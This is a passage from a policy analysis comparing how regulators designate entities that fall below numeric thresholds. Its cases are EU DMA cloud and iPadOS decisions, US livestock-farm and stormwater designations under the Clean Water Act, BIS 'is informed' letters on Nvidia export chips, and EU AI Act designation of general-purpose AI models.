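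AWS and Azure have until June 2027 to comply, but it isn't clear how much the DMA will change for their customers. Two of its duties fit cloud services fairly well: gatekeepers must let users move their data and must not restrict switching between software offered through the platform. Kirkwood finds few of the others suit cloud. Another EU law, the Data Act, already requires every cloud provider to support switching. The Commission regards the two laws as complementary. It has imposed the DMA's duties before finishing its third investigation, into whether they work for cloud at all.

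### Avoidance or a badly fitting metric

In its published reasons, the Commission does not accuse any of the three companies of trying to stay below a threshold, and the facts also suggest that none of them did. Apple gave iPadOS its own name in 2019, a year before the Commission proposed the DMA, and Apple could hardly have limited the number of iPad users without selling fewer iPads. Amazon and Microsoft sold cloud services through enterprise contracts long before the DMA existed, because large customers buy that way.

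The count of end users was close to meaningless for cloud services. For iPadOS, it was meaningful but incomplete, because it treated a customer who spends heavily on apps the same as one who spends nothing, and a vast number of business users couldn't make up for a narrow miss on end users.

However, the absence of avoidance from the record is weaker evidence than it looks, because Article 3(8) gives the Commission no reason to investigate motive. A company could deliberately stay at 44 million users and go through the whole designation process without anyone establishing that this was deliberate.

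The power to designate companies below the threshold is easier to justify against those that deliberately avoid it than against those that simply don't meet it. Companies can avoid even a well-chosen threshold, so a regulator that uses one will always need some power to designate companies below it. A company that has arranged its business to stay under the threshold also has a weak complaint if it is designated anyway. Amazon and Microsoft have a stronger complaint because they did nothing to escape the test, so the Commission has to justify their designation entirely by the effects of their services.

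Lawmakers could also replace a metric that fits badly. For cloud services, for example, they could set a threshold based on EU cloud revenue. Google Cloud's own sales would then determine whether it was covered, whereas under Article 3(8) it stays out until the Commission opens a case. However, firms would again have an incentive to stay just below the threshold, and amending the DMA could take years. Case-by-case decisions are workable in the meantime because there are only three very large providers, and the same reasoning may apply to the Commission's parallel power over AI models. But if the Commission designates two of the three cloud providers and never examines the third, Microsoft's complaint will become harder to answer.

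## Case-by-case designation of farms and stormwater sources under US water law

Under the Clean Water Act, US regulators can designate small livestock farms one at a time. They have much the same freedom not to act as the European Commission, which can leave Google Cloud undesignated without opening a case. For polluted stormwater, however, the rules under the same Act let any member of the public petition for a designation, and the regulator must answer within 90 days.

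The Clean Water Act bans anyone from discharging pollutants from a "point source", such as a pipe or a ditch, into US waters without a permit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues the permits or approves a state to issue them. A livestock farm counts as a point source if it is a "concentrated animal feeding operation" (CAFO), which usually depends on how many animals it has.

### How the rule sorts farms

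The cut-offs are in section 122.23 of title 40 of the federal regulations, which eCFR's *Concentrated animal feeding operations* reproduces. The section covers farms that confine animals for at least 45 days a year on ground where no crops or grass grow. It lists separate numbers for 13 kinds of livestock, including these two:

| Size | Mature dairy cows | Pigs of 55 pounds or more | When the farm is a CAFO |
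|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 700 or more | 2,500 or more | Always |
| Medium | 200–699 | 750–2,499 | If it discharges by one of two routes, or by designation |
| Small | Under 200 | Under 750 | Only by designation, which requires one of the same two routes |

Pollutants can reach public waters through a man-made ditch, flushing system or similar device. They can also enter a stream that crosses the farm or touches the confined animals.

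Under section 122.23(c), an official may designate any animal feeding operation that is "a significant contributor of pollutants to waters of the United States". The official must consider the farm's size, how much waste reaches the water, the farm's distance from the water, how the waste gets there, the slope, vegetation and rainfall, and any other relevant factors. Someone from the agency must also inspect the farm on site and conclude that it "should and could be regulated under the permit program".

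Suppose rain washes manure from the yard of a 690-cow dairy across a field and into a river. The farm has no ditch or stream, so the dairy is not automatically a CAFO, but an official could designate it as one after an inspection. The official could not designate a 190-cow dairy with the same runoff, because a dairy that small can be designated only if its manure enters the river through a ditch or goes directly into a stream on the farm. If a ditch carried the manure to the river, the official could designate the smaller dairy too.

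The rule also limits owners' ability to stay below the threshold by splitting a farm. Two farms under common ownership count as one if they adjoin or share a waste system, so two 400-cow dairies side by side count as one large CAFO. They would count as two medium farms if the owner built them ten miles apart with separate waste systems.

In 1975 EPA considered setting its threshold for farms with a formula that combined the number of animals with distance from water, slope and other factors. It decided that officials and farmers would find the formula too hard to apply, according to its 2001 proposal, *What Changes to the NPDES CAFO Regulations Are Being Proposed*. Instead, it chose a fixed number of animals and let officials designate farms below that number. Officials now weigh nearly the same factors when they designate a farm, so EPA kept the complicated test for the few farms that officials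 inspect.

### Farms that open just below the line

Sneeringer and Key (2011), in *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations*, examined whether livestock farms adjust their size to avoid federal and state rules for large operations. They used a regression-discontinuity design, which looks for an abrupt change at the threshold. A farm with 2,450 pigs should be much like one with 2,550, so if farms behave very differently on either side of the 2,500-pig threshold, the rule is the likely reason. Sneeringer and Key found statistical evidence of avoidance, mainly by new farms that opened just below the threshold.

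New farms did most of the avoiding, which makes sense because a farmer who has not yet built a barn can plan for 2,400 pigs at little cost, while one who already has room for 3,000 would have to leave pens empty every year. In *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture*, an earlier version of the study, Sneeringer and Key note that existing farms might also shrink or grow more slowly, and that avoidance could mean less pollution control.

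The designation power dates from the 1970s, so officials could already designate these farms when the farmers chose their sizes. The power evidently did not remove the incentive to stay small. The study does not show how much avoidance there would have been without it. That would require comparing places or periods where officials designated farms often with those where they didn't. Officials also cannot designate a farm just for avoiding the threshold. If an inspector finds that a farm with 2,400 pigs is clean, there is no ground to designate it, even if the farmer chose that number to escape the rules.

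### Why regulators designate few farms

No national count of designated farms appears to exist. GAO's *Concentrated Animal Feeding Operations* (2008) reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, could not establish how the number of CAFOs had changed over 30 years because no federal agency collected consistent, reliable data on them. EPA came closest to giving a figure in its 2001 proposal, where it acknowledged that "few operations" of medium size had permits in practice, whether by designation or otherwise. EPA estimated that there were 26,665 farms in that range.

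Lack of staff is part of the explanation. GAO's *Livestock Agriculture* (2003) found that EPA gave its livestock permit programme few resources until the mid-1990s because it gave priority to other sources of pollution, and that many farms EPA believed were polluting stayed unregulated. When EPA tightened the rules in 2003, states needed to find, permit and inspect many more farms, and GAO reported that neither the states nor EPA had worked out how to do this.

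The inspection requirement makes designation particularly slow. At an illustrative rate of 50 farms a year, one inspector would need more than 530 years to visit and write up every medium farm once. EPA called designation "time consuming and resource intensive". In 2001 it asked the public whether officials should be allowed to rely on other information about a site instead of visiting, but the rule still requires a visit.

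An official also gains little from a designation. EPA pointed out in the same proposal that if a farm is not yet a CAFO, its first discharge can generally lead only to a permit requirement, not a penalty. A farmer below the threshold can therefore wait until an inspector comes without paying a penalty for earlier pollution.

Court rulings have added to the work. GAO reported that after the Supreme Court's *Rapanos* decision of 2006, EPA believed it needed significantly more evidence to show which waters the Act covers. Two appeals court rulings, described in a petition to EPA by the campaign group Food & Water Watch (2017), also weakened the duties of farms above the threshold. In 2005 one court struck down a rule that every large CAFO must apply for a permit or show that it had no potential to discharge. In 2011 another struck down a narrower duty for farms that "proposed to discharge".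 A large farm now needs a permit only if it actually discharges, and the regulator has to discover the discharge. Designation therefore brings a small farm into a permit system that many large farms can avoid in practice.

State politics may also matter. In a state that runs its own permit programme, a state official designates farms. EPA's regional office can designate a farm there only if its pollution contributes to impairing water in another state or in Indian country. If the pollution stays within the state's borders, the state can therefore shield a farm by declining to designate it, much as a bank's home supervisor can protect the bank by never proposing an override.

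Food & Water Watch gives the example of Iowa, which had thousands of large indoor pig farms when the group filed its petition, none of them with a federal permit. EPA had already found that the state agency failed to issue permits when it should. A state that does not issue permits to its largest farms is unlikely to look for small ones to designate. But we can't tell from Iowa's figures whether the agency was short of inspectors or wanted to please farmers, since either would leave much the same record.

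Section 122.23 gives the neighbours of a polluting farm no procedure for requesting a designation and sets no deadline for the agency to reply. If the agency does not act, a court has no decision to review.

### Stormwater and the right to petition

Rain that runs off roofs and car parks picks up oil, metals, bacteria and nutrients such as phosphorus. The Clean Water Act exempts most of this runoff from permits, except in listed categories such as industrial sites, construction sites and city drains. A regulator can also require permits for other sources if their stormwater helps to push a river or lake below its water quality standard or adds significantly to pollution in federally protected waters. Lawyers call this power residual designation because it covers sources outside the listed categories.

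The regulations also let a regulator designate a stormwater source that needs controls to keep within its share of a river's pollution limit. When a river is too polluted, the authorities calculate how much of a pollutant it can take, called the total maximum daily load, and divide that amount among the sources.

Residual designation differs from farm designation in two ways. A regulator can designate a whole category of sources in a geographic area at once, without inspecting each site. Members of the public can also petition for a designation, and the regulator must make a final determination within 90 days, as Conservation Law Foundation and Charles River Watershed Association's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2022) explains. Section 113 gives outsiders no such right against FSOC, and under the EU AI Act only a panel of experts can issue the nearest equivalent, a formal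 alert to the regulator.

### The Charles River petitions

The Charles River flows through Boston and its suburbs. Studies in 2007 and 2011 identified stormwater as the main source of its phosphorus, which feeds blooms of toxic cyanobacteria (blue-green algae) in most summers, according to EPA's *Eastern Massachusetts Stormwater Petitions* (2025), a briefing for the incoming administration. EPA issued a preliminary designation for sites in three towns in 2008 but, according to JD Supra, never made it final.

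In 2013 the Conservation Law Foundation (CLF) and other groups petitioned three of EPA's regional offices. Two refused in 2014. The New England office, which covers the Charles River, replied that it was neither granting nor denying the petition. A commentator on JD Supra suspected that the office wanted to avoid judicial review, since the groups could have challenged a refusal in court.

CLF and the Charles River Watershed Association filed a new petition for the Charles on 9 May 2019, asking EPA to cover private commercial, industrial, institutional and multi-family residential properties of an acre or more. EPA's answer was due in August 2019, but the agency spent 2020 consulting interested parties and 2021 analysing data on individual properties. CLF filed similar petitions for the Mystic and Neponset rivers on 24 August 2020.

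The groups gave formal notice on 14 July 2022 that they intended to sue, which started a 60-day waiting period. EPA announced its designation on 14 September, two days after that period ended and more than three years after the deadline. The designation covered commercial, industrial and institutional properties in all three river basins with at least an acre of impervious surface, such as roofs and paving. It was narrower than the petition because EPA left out multi-family housing and counted only impervious surface toward the one-acre threshold. EPA expected about 3,500 owners to need permits.

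After the designation, EPA still had to issue a permit. The day after the announcement, CLF asked EPA to commit to a timeline for publishing a draft, according to EPA's *Timing for NPDES Draft Permit for Stormwater Discharges* (2022). EPA would not agree to publish one within six months, and the groups sued on 2 November 2022.

Mintz's *EPA Made A Mess Exercising Its Clean Water Act Residual Designation Authority* (2023), a law firm commentary, summarises Judge Richard Stearns's July 2023 ruling. Stearns dismissed two of the five counts, holding that the groups had no standing to complain that EPA had failed to notify the property owners. He kept the other three, which concerned the delay in issuing a permit, but put them on hold until September 2024. He also doubted whether EPA had to issue a permit within any particular time, and said the answer might depend on "idiosyncratic circumstances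 that remain to be developed".

The court later extended the pause to 29 November 2024. EPA published the draft permit on 31 October, and the Conservation Law Foundation credited its lawsuit for the permit in *CLF, CRWA Lawsuit Leads to Federal Permit to Reduce Pollution*. EPA also reopened the designation for comment and now called it "preliminary". It extended the comment period to 17 March 2025 and posted the comments in April, the last step listed in its *2025 Updates* (2025). EPA's *Residual Designation in the Charles River Watershed, Mystic River Watershed*, last updated in November 2025, listed no final permit, and the owners still had no new duties six and a half years after the petition.

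Meanwhile, WBUR's *Boston's rivers struggle with pollution amid increased rainfall* (2026) reports that water quality grades for the three rivers were slightly worse in 2025 than in 2024, and that a cyanobacteria bloom in the lower Charles lasted more than 80 days. Drought, heat and sewage overflows also contributed, so the missing permit can explain only part of these problems.

### How a petition forces an answer

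A regulator that ignores a small farm has made no decision that an outsider can challenge in court. A petition to designate the farm gives the regulator a deadline to either grant the request or refuse it with reasons that a court can review. If the regulator misses the deadline, it risks a lawsuit over the delay.

The threat of a lawsuit seems to have been a major reason EPA acted on the Charles River. EPA began a designation on its own initiative in 2008 but dropped it. It avoided a clear answer to the 2013 petition and let the 2019 deadline pass, then acted within days of the groups becoming free to sue. EPA had been preparing the decision for two years, so the timing doesn't prove that the threat caused it, but the threat is a good explanation for why EPA finished when it did.

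Without that pressure, EPA can delay acting on a petition. CLF petitioned EPA in February 2023 about stormwater in the Great Bay area of New Hampshire. It received EPA's *Update on Clean Water Act Residual Designation Petition for the Great Bay* (2024) almost 18 months later, after the 90 days had run out.

The petition right also covers only the first step, the decision on whether to designate. That decision has a 90-day limit, but the regulations set no comparable limit for writing the permit, so Stearns was unsure whether EPA had broken any duty. A legislator who wanted petitions to produce results would need to set a deadline for the permit as well.

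EPA's answer also created a new threshold, at one acre of hard surface. An owner with 1.05 acres could dig up a strip of car park and escape the permit. Unlike a bank that cancels derivatives in December, that owner would reduce the harm a little, since rain soaks into bare ground. EPA would need another designation to reach an owner with 0.95 acres, even one beside a badly polluted stream.

### Whether litigants set the agency's priorities

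Critics object that petitions let campaign groups decide what a regulator works on. National Law Review's *Harassing EPA in the Courts isn't in our interests* (2022) complains that the groups sued because EPA wasn't regulating fast enough for them. In the earlier dispute, the law firm Foley Hoag had raised the possibility of "sue and settle", in which an agency lets a friendly lawsuit push it into doing something it already wanted to do. Mintz wondered whether EPA had designated the properties mainly to avoid litigation, and doubted that Massachusetts rivers were in worse condition than rivers elsewhere.

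The most serious problem is that an office with only enough staff to write one such permit at a time may have to deal with the Charles River before a dirtier river that no group has petitioned about. Boston has well-organised environmental groups with lawyers, which many polluted places lack. The regulations require EPA to answer every petition within 90 days but give it no way to rank petitions by how much harm each would prevent.

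The objection is weaker for the Charles River. EPA had helped to identify stormwater as the river's main source of phosphorus before the 2019 petition, and had tried to designate some of the sources in 2008. The groups were therefore pressing EPA to finish work it had already chosen to start. They also could not decide the outcome, because EPA still had to apply the legal test, and it narrowed their request.

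Petitions have led to few designations. Mintz cites the groups' own count of two other uses of the power in California and one in Maine, and Conservation Law Foundation's *Rolling Back EPA Pollution Permits and Projects* adds Mashapaug Pond in Rhode Island. A law firm note in the National Law Review describes the Massachusetts case as the first on such a broad scale and for so many kinds of property.

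The 90-day limit may give litigants more influence than they need. EPA could hardly have consulted thousands of owners and measured their paving in three months. If the agency can't meet a deadline, it is in breach on almost every serious petition, and the groups then choose which breach to take to court. A limit of a year or 18 months would still force an answer, but it would give EPA a realistic chance to answer before anybody could sue.

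## US export letters covering chips built just under the limits

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Since 2022 it has set numerical limits above which an AI chip needs a licence to go to China. BIS can also require a licence for a chip below the limits by sending the maker an "is informed" letter. The requirement can take effect the day BIS sends the letter, whereas EPA took more than three years to answer the Charles River petition.

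These letters designate products rather than firms. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has received several, each covering only particular chips. BIS designates firms through a separate tool, the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply.

### The two limits of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) set the first limits in a rule released on 7 October 2022. It argued that China was using advanced chips to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. A chip needed a licence if it reached both of these figures:

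computing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation ≥ 4,800

chip-to-chip data rate ≥ 600 gigabytes per second.

A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. BIS used the highest speed the maker claimed in a manual or brochure. It also counted any chip that someone could program to reach the data rate, so Nvidia could not have avoided the rule with a software lock that a buyer might remove. For most licence applications, BIS would start from a presumption of refusal.

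The data rate matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once. The chips constantly exchange results, and a slow connection leaves them waiting for each other.

BIS appears to have based both limits on one product, Nvidia's A100, which had a computing performance score of 4,992 and a data rate of exactly 600. Its successor, the H100, was well above both limits. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia had to reduce only one figure. It cut the data rate to 400 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800, from late 2022, and the H800, from 2023. Both kept the full computing performance of the originals, so the H800 needed no licence even though it had more than three times the performance limit.

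Developers could work around the slower connection. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, one of the strongest of its time, on 2,048 H800s.

### The 2023 revision and the H20

BIS closed this gap a year later with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Export Compliance Daily quotes its reason, that some chips below the old limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The new rule dropped the data rate and added performance density, which is computing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip for data centres now came under control if it fitted any row of this table:

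| Computing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 or more |

The density figure makes it harder to escape the export controls by splitting a chip. If a maker splits a dense chip that scores 4,800 into three that score 1,600 each, the density stays the same, so the smaller chips remain controlled.

The rule was due to take effect in mid-November. On 23 October, officials told Nvidia that the requirement already applied to its main data-centre chips, so Chinese customers lost the remaining weeks in which they could have stocked up.

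Nvidia then designed the H20, which Bloomberg's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) describes as part of a product line "explicitly designed to comply" with US limits. The table compares the five chips, with densities calculated from their published sizes.

| Chip | Computing performance | Data rate (GB/s) | Performance density | Position under the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
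| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Reached both 2022 limits |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 19 | Reached both 2022 limits |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Below the 2022 data-rate limit of 600 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 19 | Below the 2022 data-rate limit of 600 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Below the 2023 limits of 2,400 for performance and 3.2 for density |

Nvidia's H20 chip was 1.3% below the performance limit of 2,400. At 2,400 it would have needed an export licence, because its performance density was well over 1.6. Nvidia could also restore the full chip-to-chip data rate of 900 GB/s, because the 2023 rule had removed the limit on it.

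Neither version of the rule limited how fast a chip can read its own memory. That speed matters most when people use a finished model, because the chip has to read nearly all of the model's stored numbers to produce each token (a word or part of a word). The H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes a second, so with a 70-gigabyte model it could produce at most 57 tokens a second for a single user. The H100, which has more than six times the H20's computing performance, reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second and could produce at most 48.

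### How an "is informed" letter works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2020) names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the legal basis for its main powers. The letters rest on part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts exports based on how the buyer will use them. For example, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a supercomputer in China. Exporters often don't know, or can say that they don't. Several sections of part 744 therefore let BIS inform a company that it needs a licence, whatever the company itself knows, because there is an unacceptable risk that a product will end up in a forbidden use.

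BIS doesn't have to show that any buyer has misused the product, or hold a hearing first. A senior official must authorise the notice and can give it orally if a written version follows within two working days. The requirement can apply at once, including to goods already packed for shipment. The regulations set no expiry date or yearly review, so the requirement lasts until BIS withdraws it.

According to Export Compliance Daily (2023), BIS often sends companies letters before formally changing policy. BIS wrote to chip companies in 2022, ahead of the October rule. In 2023 a lawyer told a defence conference that the letters were becoming more common and complained that BIS was not treating companies equally. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so a rival with an equivalent chip can keep selling until it gets its own letter.

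BIS doesn't publish the letters, and there is no public count of them. Outsiders usually find out about one when the recipient is a listed company that has to tell its investors about a large loss. BIS has since added the same kind of notice to its rules on foreign technology in cars. The Code of Federal Regulations section *“Is-informed” notices* allows BIS to notify an importer individually, and BIS publishes a notice only for larger groups.

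A company that objects has few ways to challenge a letter. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, anyone directly harmed by an administrative action can appeal, but the appeal goes to the Under Secretary who heads BIS, and the requirement normally stays in force during the appeal. Congress also exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on court review of agencies, so Nvidia could not have used the "arbitrary and capricious" standard under which MetLife won.

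A company can still argue that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers, though the second argument rarely succeeds. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile maker challenged its place on the Entity List, and the federal appeals court in Washington said it would intervene only if the agency had broken a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. The Act gives BIS wide discretion over what to control, so it contains few such prohibitions. In court, BIS's *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020) allows the agency to present classified evidence to the judge in private, without the company's lawyers.

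### The April 2025 letter

According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the US government told the company on 9 April that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China, to a group of other countries under US arms embargoes, or to any company headquartered in one of them. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia told the public the next day.

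On 11 April, two days after Nvidia received notice of the restriction on its H20 chip, DatacenterDynamics ran a headline saying that the government had decided against further limits on the chip, after a visit by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to President Trump's Mar-a-Lago club. Anyone who bought Nvidia shares between the notice and the company's disclosure of the letter did so on wrong information. Fortune (2025) reported that the share price fell almost 7% in after-hours trading once Nvidia disclosed the letter, and that the controls also covered the MI308, a chip from its rival AMD.

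The letter also covered any other Nvidia chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two. BIS was closing a gap in its public limits by setting a new limit in a private letter. This stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 under another name, but the company could still design a chip that fell below the new limit.

Nvidia expected charges of up to about $5.5 billion for H20 stock and for supplies it had agreed to buy. Nvidia (2025) reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion. A chip built for one market has few other buyers, so a company that designs one just below a limit risks losing almost all of its investment if the government then restricts the chip.

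### The reversal, and the position in late 2026

About three months later, the administration changed course and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The licence requirement remained, but BIS began granting licences in August 2025. Officials said they expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue, though it published no regulation setting out that share.

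Few sales followed. Chinese officials publicly questioned whether the H20 had hidden weaknesses, which put off buyers. By late October 2025 Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20s under the licences, according to Game Industry Library (2025). It had sold $4.6 billion of them in the quarter when the April letter was sent.

The H200, a stronger relative of the H100, has nearly seven times the H20's computing performance. It was far above the published limits, so BIS could control it without a letter. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Trump said in 2025 he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and that in January 2026 the government began considering applications one by one, subject to security conditions. Each licensed H200 must pass through the United States for inspection, where it incurs a 25% import tariff. Nvidia told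 investors that it had been unable to pass any of this cost on to customers, and that Chinese government restrictions had kept it from selling all the chips its licences allowed.

Records released by a House committee show that BIS approved exports of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). All were marked "Approved, not shipped".

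Sales picked up for a while. Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H20 and H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. That was about 2% of its total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter. In November the company said it had stopped these shipments, but it gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. It also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

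### The security case for speed

A letter is the fastest and least constrained designation power in the six regimes. FSOC took 17 months to designate MetLife after telling it of the review, and the European Commission took almost eight months to designate iPadOS. BIS can issue a letter in a day and does not need to hold a vote or hearing or publish its reasons.

There is a good security reason to impose these limits without first inviting public comment. The United States can't recall a chip once it is in a Chinese data centre, and a public proposal would prompt buyers to stock up. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the 72 days of the quarter before the letter, or about $64 million a day. If BIS had first allowed 60 days for comments, Nvidia could have shipped another $3.8 billion at that pace, and customers would probably have bought faster.

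Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reports the view of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the Chinese company Tencent had very likely broken the existing supercomputer controls already, by putting H20s into a site for training a large model. If the think tank was right, the general rule had already failed, because it doesn't require a licence from an exporter who doesn't know about the supercomputer.

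But the need for speed doesn't do much to justify private letters, because BIS can also issue a public rule without first inviting comments. Its 2022 chip limits took effect two weeks after it released them, while comments stayed open until December. In April 2025 it could have published a limit on memory bandwidth that applied to every maker. A general limit does take more work, because officials must check that it won't catch harmless products, so a letter makes sense when they learn that a dangerous shipment is about to leave. The H20 wasn't that kind of emergency, since it had been on sale for about a year. BIS also took nearly a year to respond to the A800, and in both cases deciding to act took much longer than any procedure would have.

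### Why critics say it invites bargaining

A licence requirement gives the government something to trade. Taking 15% of the revenue did not reduce any danger the H20 posed to national security, and if the chip posed none, the letter had little justification. The administration's better defence is that licences let it choose customers and attach conditions, and that sales would keep China's AI industry dependent on American chips. That could justify selling the H20 under licence, but not the government's share of the revenue.

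The revenue share also raised a legal problem. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 Act bars BIS from charging a fee for considering a licence application. The H200 arrangement avoids the problem, at least in form, because the 25% is a tariff on chips entering the United States for inspection.

Personal access to officials seems to have mattered too. Reuters reports that the US eased its limits on the H200 after months of lobbying by Huang. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, pushed staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over the objections of other agencies. Kessler's office would also hear any appeal against a letter. A company that depends on the same office for its next licence has good reason to negotiate rather than appeal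 or sue.

However, letters are only part of the problem. The H200 chip was above a public limit, and the bargaining over it was at least as intense, so much of the trouble comes from the government's freedom to grant or refuse licences. A letter also lets BIS create a new requirement overnight and then trade it away, without ever publishing a reason that anyone could hold it to. Congress could limit this without slowing BIS much by requiring it to publish each letter about a product within a few days, with trade secrets removed, and by making the letter lapse after six months unless BIS turned it into a rule for every maker.

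## The European Commission's power to designate AI models below the compute threshold

Like the US export rules for chips, the EU AI Act combines a numerical threshold with a power to regulate what falls below it. The Act sets stricter rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which can do many kinds of task and could cause harm across the EU. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

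### A capability test and a compute presumption

The European Commission's *Article 51* (official online text as of July 2026) places a model in the tier if it has "high impact capabilities". Article 3 of the Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. Article 51(1)(b) also lets the Commission designate a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to these. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that it can do so even if the model does not reach the compute threshold.

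The capability test moves as AI improves, but the threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding on developers, treat "most advanced" as relative to other models rather than as a fixed level of ability. An old model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore still presumed to belong in the tier, even if newer models are far more capable. Its developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities are no longer close to those of the most advanced models, but not by pointing to safety measures. A newer, more efficient model could come close to the most advanced models with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

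Read literally, Article 51 covers the efficient model without a Commission decision, because the model meets the capability test. Its developer may not realise this, because the guidelines link the duty to notify the Commission to compute rather than capability. A designation confirms that the model is covered.

The Act contains two designation powers, which differ in when the duties begin. Under Article 52(1), the Commission can designate a model that its developer failed to notify as required. The duties then date back to when the model first met the test, and the developer may face a fine. Under Article 52(4), which suits models below the threshold, the duties start when the developer learns of the decision. If a model met the test in March and the Commission acted in October, the developer would have to answer for any breaches during those seven months under Article 52(1), but not under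 Article 52(4).

### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission must consider seven criteria. *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, lists them in full. The criteria are not weighted, and only one includes a number.

| Criterion | How measurable it is |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) | Exact, and anyone can count them if the developer publishes the model. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and the annex doesn't specify which figure matters. |
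| (b) Quality or size of the training data | The developer can count tokens. Quality has no agreed unit. |
| (c) Training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | The guidelines accept estimates within 30%. Cost also depends on chip prices. |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Easy to list. The annex mentions a capability threshold for each type but gives none. |
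| (e) Benchmarks, autonomy, adaptability and access to tools | Outsiders can test a released model, but the annex sets no pass mark. |
| (f) Reach in the EU market | At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU creates a presumption of high impact. |
| (g) Registered end users | Easy to count for a service with accounts, but people who download a model need not register. The annex gives no figure. |

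Criterion (e) is closest to the legal test, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre has asked outside experts how to apply it. It published six of their studies in October 2025. One, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Joint Research Centre, 2025), proposes combining several benchmarks into a single capability score and comparing it with the score of a reference model chosen by the regulator. This would give developers a definite score to check their models against. However, one of the suggested benchmarks is HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that leading models had nearly solved by 2024. Once all good models score near the maximum, a benchmark can't show which are the most advanced, so the regulator would have to keep replacing the benchmarks.

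Capability scores also don't directly measure how dangerous a model is. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another of the six, proposes adding tests for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but finds that such tests are still in development.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) covers the last two criteria. It proposes a way to measure reach, because some harms, such as those from a biased model, matter more when many people use the model.

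It is less clear whether reach alone could justify a designation. Suppose a chatbot has 40 million European users but runs on a mediocre model. Article 51(1)(b) mentions impact as an alternative to capabilities, which supports designating the model. Yet Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, and the guidelines conclude from this that a model without such capabilities poses no systemic risk. The Commission has the better argument, because requiring such capabilities would leave the words "or an impact" without effect, but the developer would still have a serious case in court.

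### From an alert to a court case

The Commission can start a designation on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, the panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must describe the facts and the reasons for the panel's suspicion, and name a contact at the developer.

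Article 52(4) has a small drafting problem. It refers only to alerts about a concrete risk, although an alert that a model meets the conditions in Article 51 seems a more natural basis for designation. If the Commission acted on an alert of the second kind, the developer might argue that it had relied on the wrong kind of alert. The Commission could avoid this dispute by treating the alert as information and designating the model on its own initiative.

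After an alert, the Commission may investigate, but it must first inform the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can ask the developer for documents and, in some circumstances, test the model itself. An alert does not oblige it to do either, or to reach a decision by a set date.

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act sets no deadline for a designation and does not provide for a hearing. The developer still has a right to be heard, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives that right to anyone facing an adverse individual decision. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the tier and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

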